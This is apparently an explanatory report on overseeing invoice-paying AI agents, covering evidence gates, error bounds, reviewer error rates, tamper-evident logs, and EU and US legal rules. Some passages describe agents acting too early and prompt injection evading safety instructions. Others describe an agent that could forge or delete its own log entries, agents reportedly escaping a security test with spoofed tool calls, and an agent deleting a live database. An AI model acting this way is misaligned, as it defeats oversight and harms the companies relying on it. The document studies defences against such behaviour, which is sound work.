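To check the amount, an example procedure in *TRACE* (2026) uses a three-way match between the purchase order, the receipt and the invoice. Without the receipt, the agent could approve a bill for work that the supplier never did. Searching by invoice number can miss duplicates, because a supplier may resend an invoice with a slightly different number. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a component that looks for near matches across several fields.

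Approval depends on the rules in force at the time. In a test case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400 if it is within the supervisor's limit. The first policy file gives a limit of 100,000, but a later notice lowered it to 50,000 four days before the request. The agent should register the payment and refer the approval to the finance manager.

The evidence must also concern the right item. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two charges for the same amount, where reading one doesn't establish the amount of the other. Likewise, if a supplier bills €4,180.00 every month, the approval for October doesn't cover November.

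A person should review the finished list. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for 12 tools, it found 46% of the 50 conditions that experts had identified, or 88% under a looser comparison. Testing and repair raised the 88% to 96%, and experts added the last two conditions in less than a minute per tool. Even then, the lists could still be missing conditions that the experts hadn't identified.

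### How much proof each action needs

*CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents, estimates the risk of a step by multiplying the chance of an error by its consequences. It sorts actions into four classes: reading, reversible, compensable and irreversible. People can't undo a compensable action, but they can make up for it, for example with a refund. Human approval is available only for compensable and irreversible actions.

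The agent shouldn't choose a tool's class itself. In *L3M* (2026), the program that runs the agent classifies each tool by the least reversible effect the tool can have. This would catch a tool with a harmless-sounding name, such as "update supplier", that can redirect every future payment.

A payment's class also depends on its details. A regular supplier can deduct an overpayment from its next bill, but money sent to a stranger may be unrecoverable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly argues for considering reversibility in each permission decision instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky.

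An accounts department could use four levels:

| Level | Example | Minimum proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report or draft | Entering the total in a draft payment | A cited region |
| 2. Reversible change | Marking an invoice as ready for approval | A cited region, plus a second reading by a different method |
| 3. Payment the company could probably recover | Paying a regular supplier's confirmed account | An independent source for every condition, and approval under the current rules |
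| 4. Payment it probably couldn't recover, or a change of bank details | First payment to a new account | Everything in level 3, a new confirmation from the supplier, and a second person's sign-off |

At level 1, a cited region is enough because someone can still correct the draft before anything happens. At level 2, a second reading is justified because colleagues may rely on the entry before anyone notices a mistake, and the reading takes little effort since software does it.

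Level 3 requires a source that the invoice's sender doesn't control, because a second reading of the same invoice can't reveal fraud. It doesn't require a new phone call for each payment, because one confirmed account number can support many payments, and staff who have to call every supplier every month may stop listening carefully.

At level 4, the company could lose the whole amount. The second person should see the supplier's confirmation as well as the agent's report, because signing off on the report alone adds no new evidence. A company may also want to move very large payments up a level.

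### A gate outside the model

The model could apply these levels itself, but current models often act too early. Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations of models and agent software, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight of the ten were right more than 90% of the time in 86 cases where the model only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. In 131 other cases, where the agent had to gather the evidence and then take one action, success rates were 31% to 61%.

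The cases differed, so the gap only roughly measures what goes wrong between judging and acting. But agents often acted before they had the evidence, or stopped looking for it too soon. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. A program can block actions attempted before the evidence is found.

Zhang and colleagues published a design for such a program in May 2026, which they call evidence-carrying agents. It works as follows:

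1. The model reads the screen and proposes an action.
2. The program looks up the conditions for that action.
3. Separate checkers examine the original screen or document, using OCR, the element tree and the accessibility tree. They issue a certificate for each thing they find.
4. A fixed rule, the gate, compares the certificates with the conditions. It ignores the model's own statements.
5. The gate allows the action, asks a person or blocks it, and the program logs the decision with the evidence.

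These certificates are plain data records, unlike the certificates behind digital signatures. One for the invoice's account number might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Type | Document field |
| Value | DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 |
| Region | The line with the account number on page 1 |
| Source | Invoice scan, captured 09:12:40 UTC |
| Checker | OCR program |
| Confidence | 0.98 |
| Time | 09:13:05 UTC |
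| Trust label | Untrusted document |

The trust label prevents the invoice from authorising its own payment. The OCR program can certify that the number appears on the page, but the account condition also needs a certificate from a trusted source, such as the supplier record.

The gate allows an action only if every condition has a matching certificate with enough confidence and trust. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate refers the decision to a person. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts a condition or a required source is missing. Strong evidence for four conditions can't make up for a failure on the fifth. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* applies the same principle to accuracy scores, so that a good average can't hide errors in amounts or account numbers.

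A computer-use agent makes a payment by clicking, so the gate has to detect that this particular click sends money. It also has to compare the completed form with the certificates, because the checkers could certify €4,180.00 while the agent types €41,800.00. Zhang and colleagues wrote five lists of conditions for general actions such as clicking, typing and sending, so a company would have to write its own list for payments.

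### The error bound

The gate can still make mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues show that their probability has an upper limit:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ L + B + (ε₁ + ε₂ + …)

The left side is the chance that an action is allowed because of the model's unsupported statements when the gate should have asked or blocked. L is the chance that the list omits an action-critical condition, and B is the chance that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. Each unsupported condition has its own ε, the chance that the checkers wrongly certify that condition.

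Suppose the agent proposes a payment for which neither the account number nor the approval has real support. If L is 1%, B is 0.1%, and the two checking errors are 0.5% and 0.2%, the limit is 1.8%, so the gate would wrongly allow at most 18 out of 1,000 such payments on average. This limit is not the error rate for all payments, because most have no unsupported conditions.

In this example, even perfect checkers couldn't bring the limit below 1.1%. If the company forgot to include duplicates in its list, L would be 100% for every payment, and the formula would guarantee nothing.

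Requiring two checkers to agree can reduce ε considerably. If each is wrong 0.5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.0025% of the time. But if both read the same smudged scan, the rate could remain close to 0.5%.

### How much the test results prove

Zhang and colleagues found 1,103 unsupported action-critical claims in 500 tasks. All of them led to unsafe actions in an agent without defences, 547 did when the model had only written safety instructions, and none did with certificates. In a larger comparison of 7,488 tasks, an agent whose model certified its own evidence carried out 100% of the unsafe actions, as did the undefended agent.

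The 0% and 100% scores largely follow from the design of the test. It replayed recorded plans instead of running live agents, and the larger comparison assumed that the certificates were correct. Under those conditions, a gate that blocks every action without a valid certificate has to score 0%, and an agent with no gate scores 100% because nothing stops it. In a separate simulation, the undefended agent carried out only 47.3% of the unsafe actions.

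The self-certification result probably also comes from the rules, since versions with no source labels or with shortened lists scored exactly 100% too. It doesn't measure how often a real model would approve its own mistakes. The reasoning behind it is still sound, because a model that has accepted a false claim has no basis for refusing to certify it.

The 547 is more informative because it depended on the model's behaviour. In the larger comparison, safety instructions failed to prevent 51% of unsafe actions when someone had planted a malicious instruction, and 86% when the danger came from a false belief. Five versions of a GPT-5.4 safety judge still allowed 79% to 99% of unsafe actions, and with the strictest version, only 71% of legitimate tasks were completed.

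Tests with working checkers give better evidence for the gate. On 200 constructed tasks, it stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 legitimate ones. In a live browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions, allowed 30 of 35 legitimate ones and referred the other five to the user. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be a few percent. In adversarial tests, 15% of attempts got past the gate at first, but none of 1,700 did after the researchers strengthened the checkers.

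These tests were much simpler than a month of real invoices, and the researchers built the tasks themselves. The gate also needs more than one source. When it used only one, 40% of the unsafe actions based on false beliefs got through. A scanned invoice provides only pixels, so the second source has to come from elsewhere.

The supplier's portal may not be enough to confirm an order, because the supplier controls both the portal and the invoice. If the supplier changes an order without asking, the page's text, image and structure will all show the same incorrect order. The company needs its own copy of the order or confirmation from the employee who placed it.

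### Reviewers make mistakes too

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping human confirmation for financial transfers, but people also approve actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action approved 96 of the 238 that went beyond the request, or 40.3%.

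Another group of participants first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. About 60% of the excessive actions went through, mostly because participants approved them when asked.

Trained accounts staff may do better, but even a reviewer who misses 40% of errors can be useful for checking the payments a gate lets through. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the gate's, the 18 wrong payments in the earlier example would fall to about seven. Without the gate, the same reviewer would miss about 400 of the 1,000 errors. The mistakes won't be fully independent if the reviewer sees only the evidence that the gate wrongly accepted.

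Citations don't help much if people don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. They checked a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%).

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even the chatbot whose references got the most attention had a click rate of only about 12%. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found no evidence that people noticed invalid references, even when they spent more time on the answer. These were everyday questions, and people may be more careful when spending their employer's money. Still, a citation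 can lead people to trust a claim that nobody has checked.

Showing the evidence next to the claim removes the need to click, but it can make a wrong claim more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlighted facts. Highlights cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised the share of correct answers that students judged correct from 79% to 84%, but lowered the share of wrong answers that students caught from 72% to 55%.

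At those rates, highlights improve overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. That improvement is of little use to an accounts department, where the reviewer's job is to catch the few invoices that are wrong.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting a computer-use agent's work to 12 reviewers. Reviewers caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with linked citations, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Several reviewers accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

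The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative. In a follow-up with 12 other people, an improved checklist had no meaningful effect on accuracy. But when reviewers accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the checklist (4.8 out of 7 on average) than without it (3.6). The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed.

Reviewers seem to benefit from having less to read. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found that only about a quarter of the steps in 96 web-agent runs contained evidence for the answer. In a test with 14 people, those who used a tool that picked out the relevant pages finished faster. The tool found 86% of those pages, so it can also leave out important evidence. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people successfully verified 94% of claims when given ranked evidence step by step, compared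 with 74% when given a selected set.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer, because tired reviewers start approving automatically. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically.

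The department should therefore send people only the cases that need judgement. For each case, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends showing the reviewer the value, the original text and its location, any conversion, and the results of the checks. For a new account number, the reviewer could type the number the supplier gave by phone and let the program compare the two, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than clicking "Approve".

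The department should also record whether the reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed something that was right, or passed on an unclear case. It will discover some accepted errors only when a supplier complains or someone audits the accounts.

### The invoice at the gate

Paying €4,180.00 to a regular supplier's confirmed account is a level 3 action. After the agent's first pass, the gate has this evidence:

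| Condition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The name on the invoice matches the supplier record | Met |
| Account | Two separate readings match the number the supplier confirmed by phone on 12 March 2026 | Met |
| Amount | The totals agree, but the invoice bills four visits and the order lists five; the agent hasn't read page 2 or the lower part of the order | Contradicted |
| Approval | The head of department approved €4,180.00 under the current rules | Met |
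| No duplicate | The bank's payment list and the company's accounts show no matching or similar payment | Met |

The gate blocks the payment. The agent opens page 2 and finds no credit note. At the bottom of the order page, it finds an amendment that changes five visits at €760.00 to four at €950.00. This would explain the difference, but the supplier controls the portal, so the gate still doesn't accept the amount.

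When the program asks, the employee who ordered the work confirms that she agreed to the change and that the crew came four times. The program stores her answer as a certificate. It then searches for duplicates again, in case someone has paid the invoice in the meantime, and compares the completed payment form with the certificates. Everything matches, so the gate allows the click on "Send".

If the invoice had a new account number, the payment would move to level 4. The gate would block it until the supplier confirmed the number and a second person signed off.

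## Keeping records that others can rely on

Years later, a tax inspector may examine the invoice, or the supplier may sue over a fifth visit. By then, the employee who confirmed the work may have left and the supplier may have replaced its portal, leaving the company with only what it stored, a situation archivists plan for.

### Provenance and original order

In archival science, the principle of provenance means keeping the records of one person or organisation together and separate from other records. France adopted it for its regional archives in 1841. The related principle of original order means keeping the records in the order their creator used.

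For an agent, the first principle means that everything from one run belongs together: the screenshots, the readings, the gate's decisions and the bank's records. A company may store these in different systems, but they should all carry the same run number so that someone can reassemble them.

The second principle matters because a screenshot can mislead outside its sequence. Suppose an auditor receives only two items from the invoice run, the gate's message "Payment blocked: number of visits differs" and the bank's confirmation page. Together they suggest that the company paid an invoice its own software had rejected. The full sequence also includes the amendment to the order, the employee's confirmation and the gate's second decision. Archivists use the term "archival bond" for the link between a record and the others from the same activity. To preserve this link, the program should store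 each image with its step number and the actions before and after it. Timestamps alone are not enough, because two items can have the same timestamp and a computer may correct its clock during a run.

### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, has led the InterPARES projects on trustworthy digital records since 1999. Her work separates three qualities that people often combine under "trustworthy":

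| Quality | Meaning | For the record of the gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The record can stand for the fact it describes, because it is complete and came from a controlled procedure | The program wrote the entry automatically at the time, with every required field |
| Accuracy | The content is correct and precise | The entry gives the amount as €4,180.00, and that was the amount |
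| Authenticity | The record is what it claims to be, and nobody has tampered with it | The entry comes from this run, and nobody has changed it since |

A record can be authentic but inaccurate. For example, if a faulty scanner changes a digit on an invoice, the company can preserve an authentic copy of the inaccurate scan. Authenticity has two parts, identity and integrity. A hash helps show that the record hasn't changed since the hash was made, but the record also needs details that identify it, such as its creator, its date and the run it belongs to.

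The creator of a record is responsible for making it reliable, and nobody can do that afterwards. An entry that an employee writes from memory a month later may be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than one the program wrote at the time. Whoever stores the record later is responsible for keeping it authentic. It makes sense to give the two jobs to different people, so that the team running the agent can't alter its records unnoticed.

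### Checking stored files

The Open Archival Information System (OAIS), an international standard that began with the space agencies, describes what an archive has to store besides the file itself. That includes an identifier, the file's context, its history, its access rights and its "fixity information", usually a hash. PREMIS, a standard set of preservation details maintained by the US Library of Congress, adds a format for recording what happens to a file. Each check becomes an event with a date, a result and the person or program responsible:

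| PREMIS item | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Screenshot of order 7731 |
| Event | Fixity check |
| Date | 3 February 2027 |
| Agent | Storage-checking program |
| Outcome | Pass: the SHA-256 hash matches the recorded one |

Neither standard sets an interval between checks. If the program checks every three months, and the screenshot passes in May but fails in August, the damage happened between those dates. The company can then replace the file with a good copy if it has one in a separate system. A company that first checks its files when a lawsuit begins may find that every copy is damaged.

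Old files also need software that can open them. If the company converts a file to a newer format, it can record the conversion as another event.

### Drawing the run as a graph

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a common vocabulary for the history of data. It has three kinds of item. An entity is a thing, such as a screenshot or a claim. An activity is something that happens, such as a capture or a payment. An agent is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for an activity. Part of the invoice run looks like this:

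| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Order screenshot | was generated by | Capture |
| Capture | was associated with | Capture program 3.2 |
| Reading | used | Invoice image and order screenshot |
| The two totals | were generated by | Reading |
| Comparison | used | The two totals |
| Claim "the totals are equal" | was generated by | Comparison |
| Payment | used | The claim and the employee's confirmation |
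| Payment | was associated with | Computer-use agent |
| Computer-use agent | acted on behalf of | Accounts department |

An auditor can follow these links backwards from the payment to the two images. The company can also follow them forwards, so if it finds a bug in capture program 3.2, it can list every payment that depended on a screenshot from that version.

However, "used" records only influence, and Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support. The graph therefore also needs links for support and contradiction, which the program can take from each claim's source records.

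### A log with linked entries

Anyone with access to an ordinary log can change an entry without leaving a trace. In a hash-linked log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry = H(text of entry + hash of previous entry)

H is the hash method, such as SHA-256. Here are three entries from the invoice run, with invented four-character hashes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
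|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:15:32 Gate blocks payment: number of visits differs | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:19:48 Employee confirms four visits | a41f | 5d02 |
| 3 | 09:21:20 Gate allows payment | 5d02 | c8e7 |

Suppose someone changes "blocks" to "allows" in entry 1. Its hash changes to, say, 19b3, but entry 2 still contains a41f, so the change is visible. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no longer exists. But nothing comes after entry 3, so deleting it leaves no broken link. And anyone who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 1 and recalculate all the hashes. The company therefore needs to keep a recent hash somewhere that people who can rewrite the log can't reach.

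*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logging program that groups entries into batches of 100. It hashes the entries in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This last hash is the root of a structure called a Merkle tree, and a change to any entry changes it. The program then combines each root with that of the previous batch and publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls, but the entries stay private.

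They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. These are the shares of changes that each version detected:

| Tampering | Linked entries only | With batches | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second, internally consistent log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

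The 90% reflects the problem with the last entry. The other figures follow largely from the design, and ten positions are too few to reveal rare software faults. Still, the last row shows why a company can't settle a dispute with a log that it alone controls. The company could keep two versions and show whichever suits it.

The linking and batching took about 48 millionths of a second per entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publication costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain network, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They acknowledge that a timestamp authority may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain if the parties agree on one in advance. A company that already timestamps its screenshots can send the log's latest root to the same service, for example every hour and after each payment.

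### Why the agent must not write its own record

Linked hashes protect an entry only after it has been written. If the agent can write to the log, it can add "Employee confirms four visits" without asking the employee, and the false entry will have a valid hash. If it can also delete entries, it can remove the record of a failed attempt before the next timestamp.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A record of a tool call should therefore come from the program that ran the tool.

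As with the capture record, the program around the model should write every log entry, using an account that can add entries but not change them. The log should also include the agent's messages, labelled as asserted evidence. Deleting an entry should require a person who doesn't run the agent.

Even then, an action that bypasses the program leaves no entry, and Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their log can't reveal such a gap. The company can look for gaps by comparing the log with records kept by others. For example, the bank may list a payment from the agent's account that doesn't appear in the log.

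### What the new proposals prove and assume

These protections are still uncommon in research. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works related to tracing agents and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. Several 2026 proposals are meant to fill that gap.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that packs a whole run into one file, signs it, timestamps it and adds it to a Merkle log. In tests, the software rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through a common connection standard. But it captured only 65% of the evidence that the test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. It can also replay a run using the stored model responses, although only two of ten runs with tools finished that way. Seyedkazemi Ardebili states that the system's main assumption is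 that whoever holds the signing key can be trusted, since they could sign a false file and no later check would detect it.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, focus their proposal on linking a run to its result. Their main example is program code. After an agent's work leads to a code change, a program signs a statement that identifies the change, the sessions that produced it, the model and the person responsible. For the invoice, the result would be the bank's payment reference. The link helps auditors because they usually start with the payment and have to find the run behind it. As with Content Credentials, a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is true. It also doesn't show that the statement is complete, or prevent anyone from deleting it. The proposal describes the components but doesn't report on them in use.

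Kainan and Hershman include the model's reasoning in the session log, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. Leaving it out loses little for a payment, since the reasoning is only asserted evidence.

Solozobov's method tests whether an auditor can answer a particular question from the stored records. It checks eight kinds of information separately, including who acted, with whose authority, under which policy and on which data. In one test case, from July 2025, an AI agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a company's live database. The deletion was well documented, but no single record showed what rules had authorised it. Solozobov also warns that a record is often evidence for something close to what the auditor wants to know, but not for the thing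 itself. For example, the gate's log shows that it allowed the payment, but not that the bank made it. In 140 invented scenarios and three real incidents, the method's completeness scores ranged from 53.6% to 100%. Solozobov presents these scores as a test of the software, not as evidence about agents in general.

| Proposal | What it can prove | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Nobody has changed the entries since publication | Every action reached the log, and someone kept the contents |
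| NovaFabric | Nobody has changed the file since signing | The holder of the key is honest |
| Agentic process evidence | A known signer linked these sessions to this result | The statement is true and complete, and nobody deletes it |
| Decision Evidence Maturity Model | Nothing about tampering; it tests whether records answer a given question | The records are genuine |

The first three mostly address the same problem, which the company can also solve with a simple hash-linked log and a timestamp. Solozobov's check is the better place to start, because protecting a log doesn't help an auditor if the log doesn't record who approved the payment.

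### Reconstructing a run from its log

A log can contain every event and still lack the links between them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when a model fills in such a link. They took 64 cases from saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. Each case concerned one action, such as a transfer, and one value, such as the recipient's account number. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the logs and answered three questions:

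1. Does the value appear in the user's request?
2. Which earlier records contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The agents had cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3". In one case, "in-3" meant the result of opening a bill. A reader needs a table linking labels to records to know this, and Yun and colleagues supplied the table in some tests and withheld it in others. Without it, the correct answer to the third question in 28 of the cases was that the evidence was insufficient. These are the results for those 28 cases:

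| Reader | Table supplied? | Supported answers | Correctly declined to answer | Unsupported answers | Unsupported, but matching the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet found every record that contained the value, but then guessed which one the agent had cited. Most guesses were right, so a test that only counted correct answers would have missed the problem. Across all 64 cases, adding the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but it raised the number that the available evidence justified from 26 to 49.

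Asking a second model isn't a reliable safeguard. In 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. The agents' explanations didn't help the models find the values either. When Yun and colleagues added the explanations and citations to the tool log, Luna's score on the second question fell from 60 to 55 out of 64, and Sonnet's from 64 to 63.

An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in every case. The company should therefore store the table of labels with the run and let a program follow the links. A model can still help summarise the findings.

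The cases came from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. The tables were missing because Yun and colleagues removed them, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes, and monitor the system in use.

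Article 19 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep the automatic logs under their control. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

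None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in an amendment signed on 8 July. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including the two examples above.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The amendment didn't change the wording of the three articles. Systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

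The technical details are also unsettled. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the EU had published only one of the planned official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes or signatures. The non-binding *12 records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, recommends protecting logs against unauthorised changes.

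Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the Annex III list, so the agent in the example probably won't have to meet these rules. Tax law matters more here. Germany, for example, generally requires businesses to keep invoices for eight years. Logs kept for only six months would be gone by the time an inspector asked in year five how the company approved the payment.

### Personal data in screenshots

The argument for keeping every screenshot is that nobody can predict which one a dispute will depend on. A screenshot that seems irrelevant today may be the only proof that the agent never opened the second page. But screenshots also capture whatever else is visible, such as a colleague's message about an illness, and a store of thousands of them would be valuable to a thief.

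The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. It also gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a duty to keep logs doesn't allow a company to keep every screenshot indefinitely.

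The log itself should therefore contain hashes and short descriptions, with the images stored separately. The company can then delete an image without breaking the links between entries. Before that, it can redact the image by removing the parts it doesn't need:

1. The program hashes the original when it captures the screen.
2. A person or program makes a copy with the unrelated personal data blacked out.
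3. The program signs a record with both hashes, the position of the redaction, the reason and who made it.
4. The company encrypts the original, restricts access to it and sets a deletion date.

While the original exists, an independent reviewer can confirm that the redacted copy differs from it only in the blacked-out area. Once the original is deleted, readers can't use its hash to check this, because the redacted copy has a different hash, so they have to trust the signed record.

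The program can avoid this by dividing the screenshot into strips at capture and combining their hashes in a small Merkle tree. With four strips, the calculation is:

root = H(H(h₁ + h₂) + H(h₃ + h₄))

Suppose the third strip shows a colleague's message. The company deletes that strip but keeps its hash, h₃. A checker can compute the other three hashes from the remaining image, combine them with h₃, and compare the result with the original root. A match shows that the visible strips are unchanged. If a deleted strip contained only a name, someone could try to recover the name by hashing likely ones. The program should therefore add a secret random number to each strip before hashing, and delete that number along with the strip.

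NovaFabric also produces a signed record of each redaction. After its rules were repaired, they removed all 14 kinds of planted password and access key and left nine harmless look-alikes alone. This result doesn't show how well NovaFabric would find names or medical details in a screenshot.

The company can also limit access by encrypting entries. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each entry has its own key, so an auditor who needs three entries out of a thousand receives only three keys. Destroying a key makes its entry unreadable only if nobody can recreate the key. The program derives each entry's key from a batch key, and each batch key from a master secret, so anyone who still has the master secret can recreate them all. For screenshots that the company plans to delete, a separate random key for each file is safer. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies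 the GDPR depends on the circumstances.

For the invoice run, a company in Germany could start with these periods and have a lawyer check them:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, approval, bank record and source records | Eight years | A tax inspector may ask for them |
| Screenshots that the source records cite, redacted | Eight years | Nobody can check the claims without them |
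| Encrypted originals of those screenshots | About three years, the usual limit for contract claims | The supplier may challenge a redaction |
| Other screenshots from the run | Six months | They help to investigate errors |
| Log, label table, hashes and deletion records | As long as any item above | They connect the remaining records and explain the gaps |

If a dispute looks likely, the company should stop deleting any records from that run, including the six-month screenshots. A court may otherwise treat the routine deletion as destruction of evidence.

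## Measuring a system against the requirements

Before a company decides how many payments to leave to the agent, it needs to know how often the agent misreads a total and how often its checks miss bad claims. Good records let an auditor reconstruct a single payment, but they don't show these rates. Courts have a similar problem with forensic methods. A fingerprint examiner may explain one match very clearly without showing how often examiners are wrong.

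### What courts and forensic scientists expect of a method

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the results. It suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential error rate
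- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The error rate is the hardest of these to supply for an invoice agent. A vendor can usually quote a score on a public benchmark, but not an error rate on one company's scans.

In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed forensic methods such as fingerprint and bite-mark comparison. It distinguished foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it can produce repeatable and accurate results, with a measured error rate. It is valid as applied if the examiner in a given case is able to use it properly and did so.

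PCAST accepted that fingerprint comparison has foundational validity, but one study suggested that false matches could be as frequent as 1 in 306, and another as frequent as 1 in 18. With that much variation for one method, a company shouldn't assume that a published error rate applies to its own agent. A benchmark can show that models can read invoices, but the company has to test its agent on its own invoices, with its own settings, to find out whether the agent reads them properly.

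PCAST also favoured blind proficiency tests, in which examiners handle a test case without knowing that it is one, because people may take more care when they know they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed such cases into its ordinary work since 2015. An accounts department can do the same by adding invoices with known errors to the normal queue, with nothing to identify them to the agent or the reviewers. The program should block payment of these invoices after the gate's decision.

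### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies the reliability test to expert witnesses, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover that case. The latest draft, in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would ordinarily require the party to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate.

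According to the draft's explanatory note, a court would usually consider several factors, including whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone else can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. A Rule 902(13) certification, which can authenticate a screenshot, would not be enough because it doesn't establish that the output is reliable.

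The rule would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. An AI system's conclusion that an invoice is forged would probably qualify, but its statement that the total is €4,180.00 probably wouldn't, since anyone can read a total.

Draft Evidence Rule 707 has no legal force. The committee published an earlier version for comment in August 2025. Some respondents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases, but others saw no problem yet. On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the text but decided to consult technology experts before taking it further. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, covers Rules 104 and 902 but not 707. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026),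 the rule was more than three years from taking effect in any form. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

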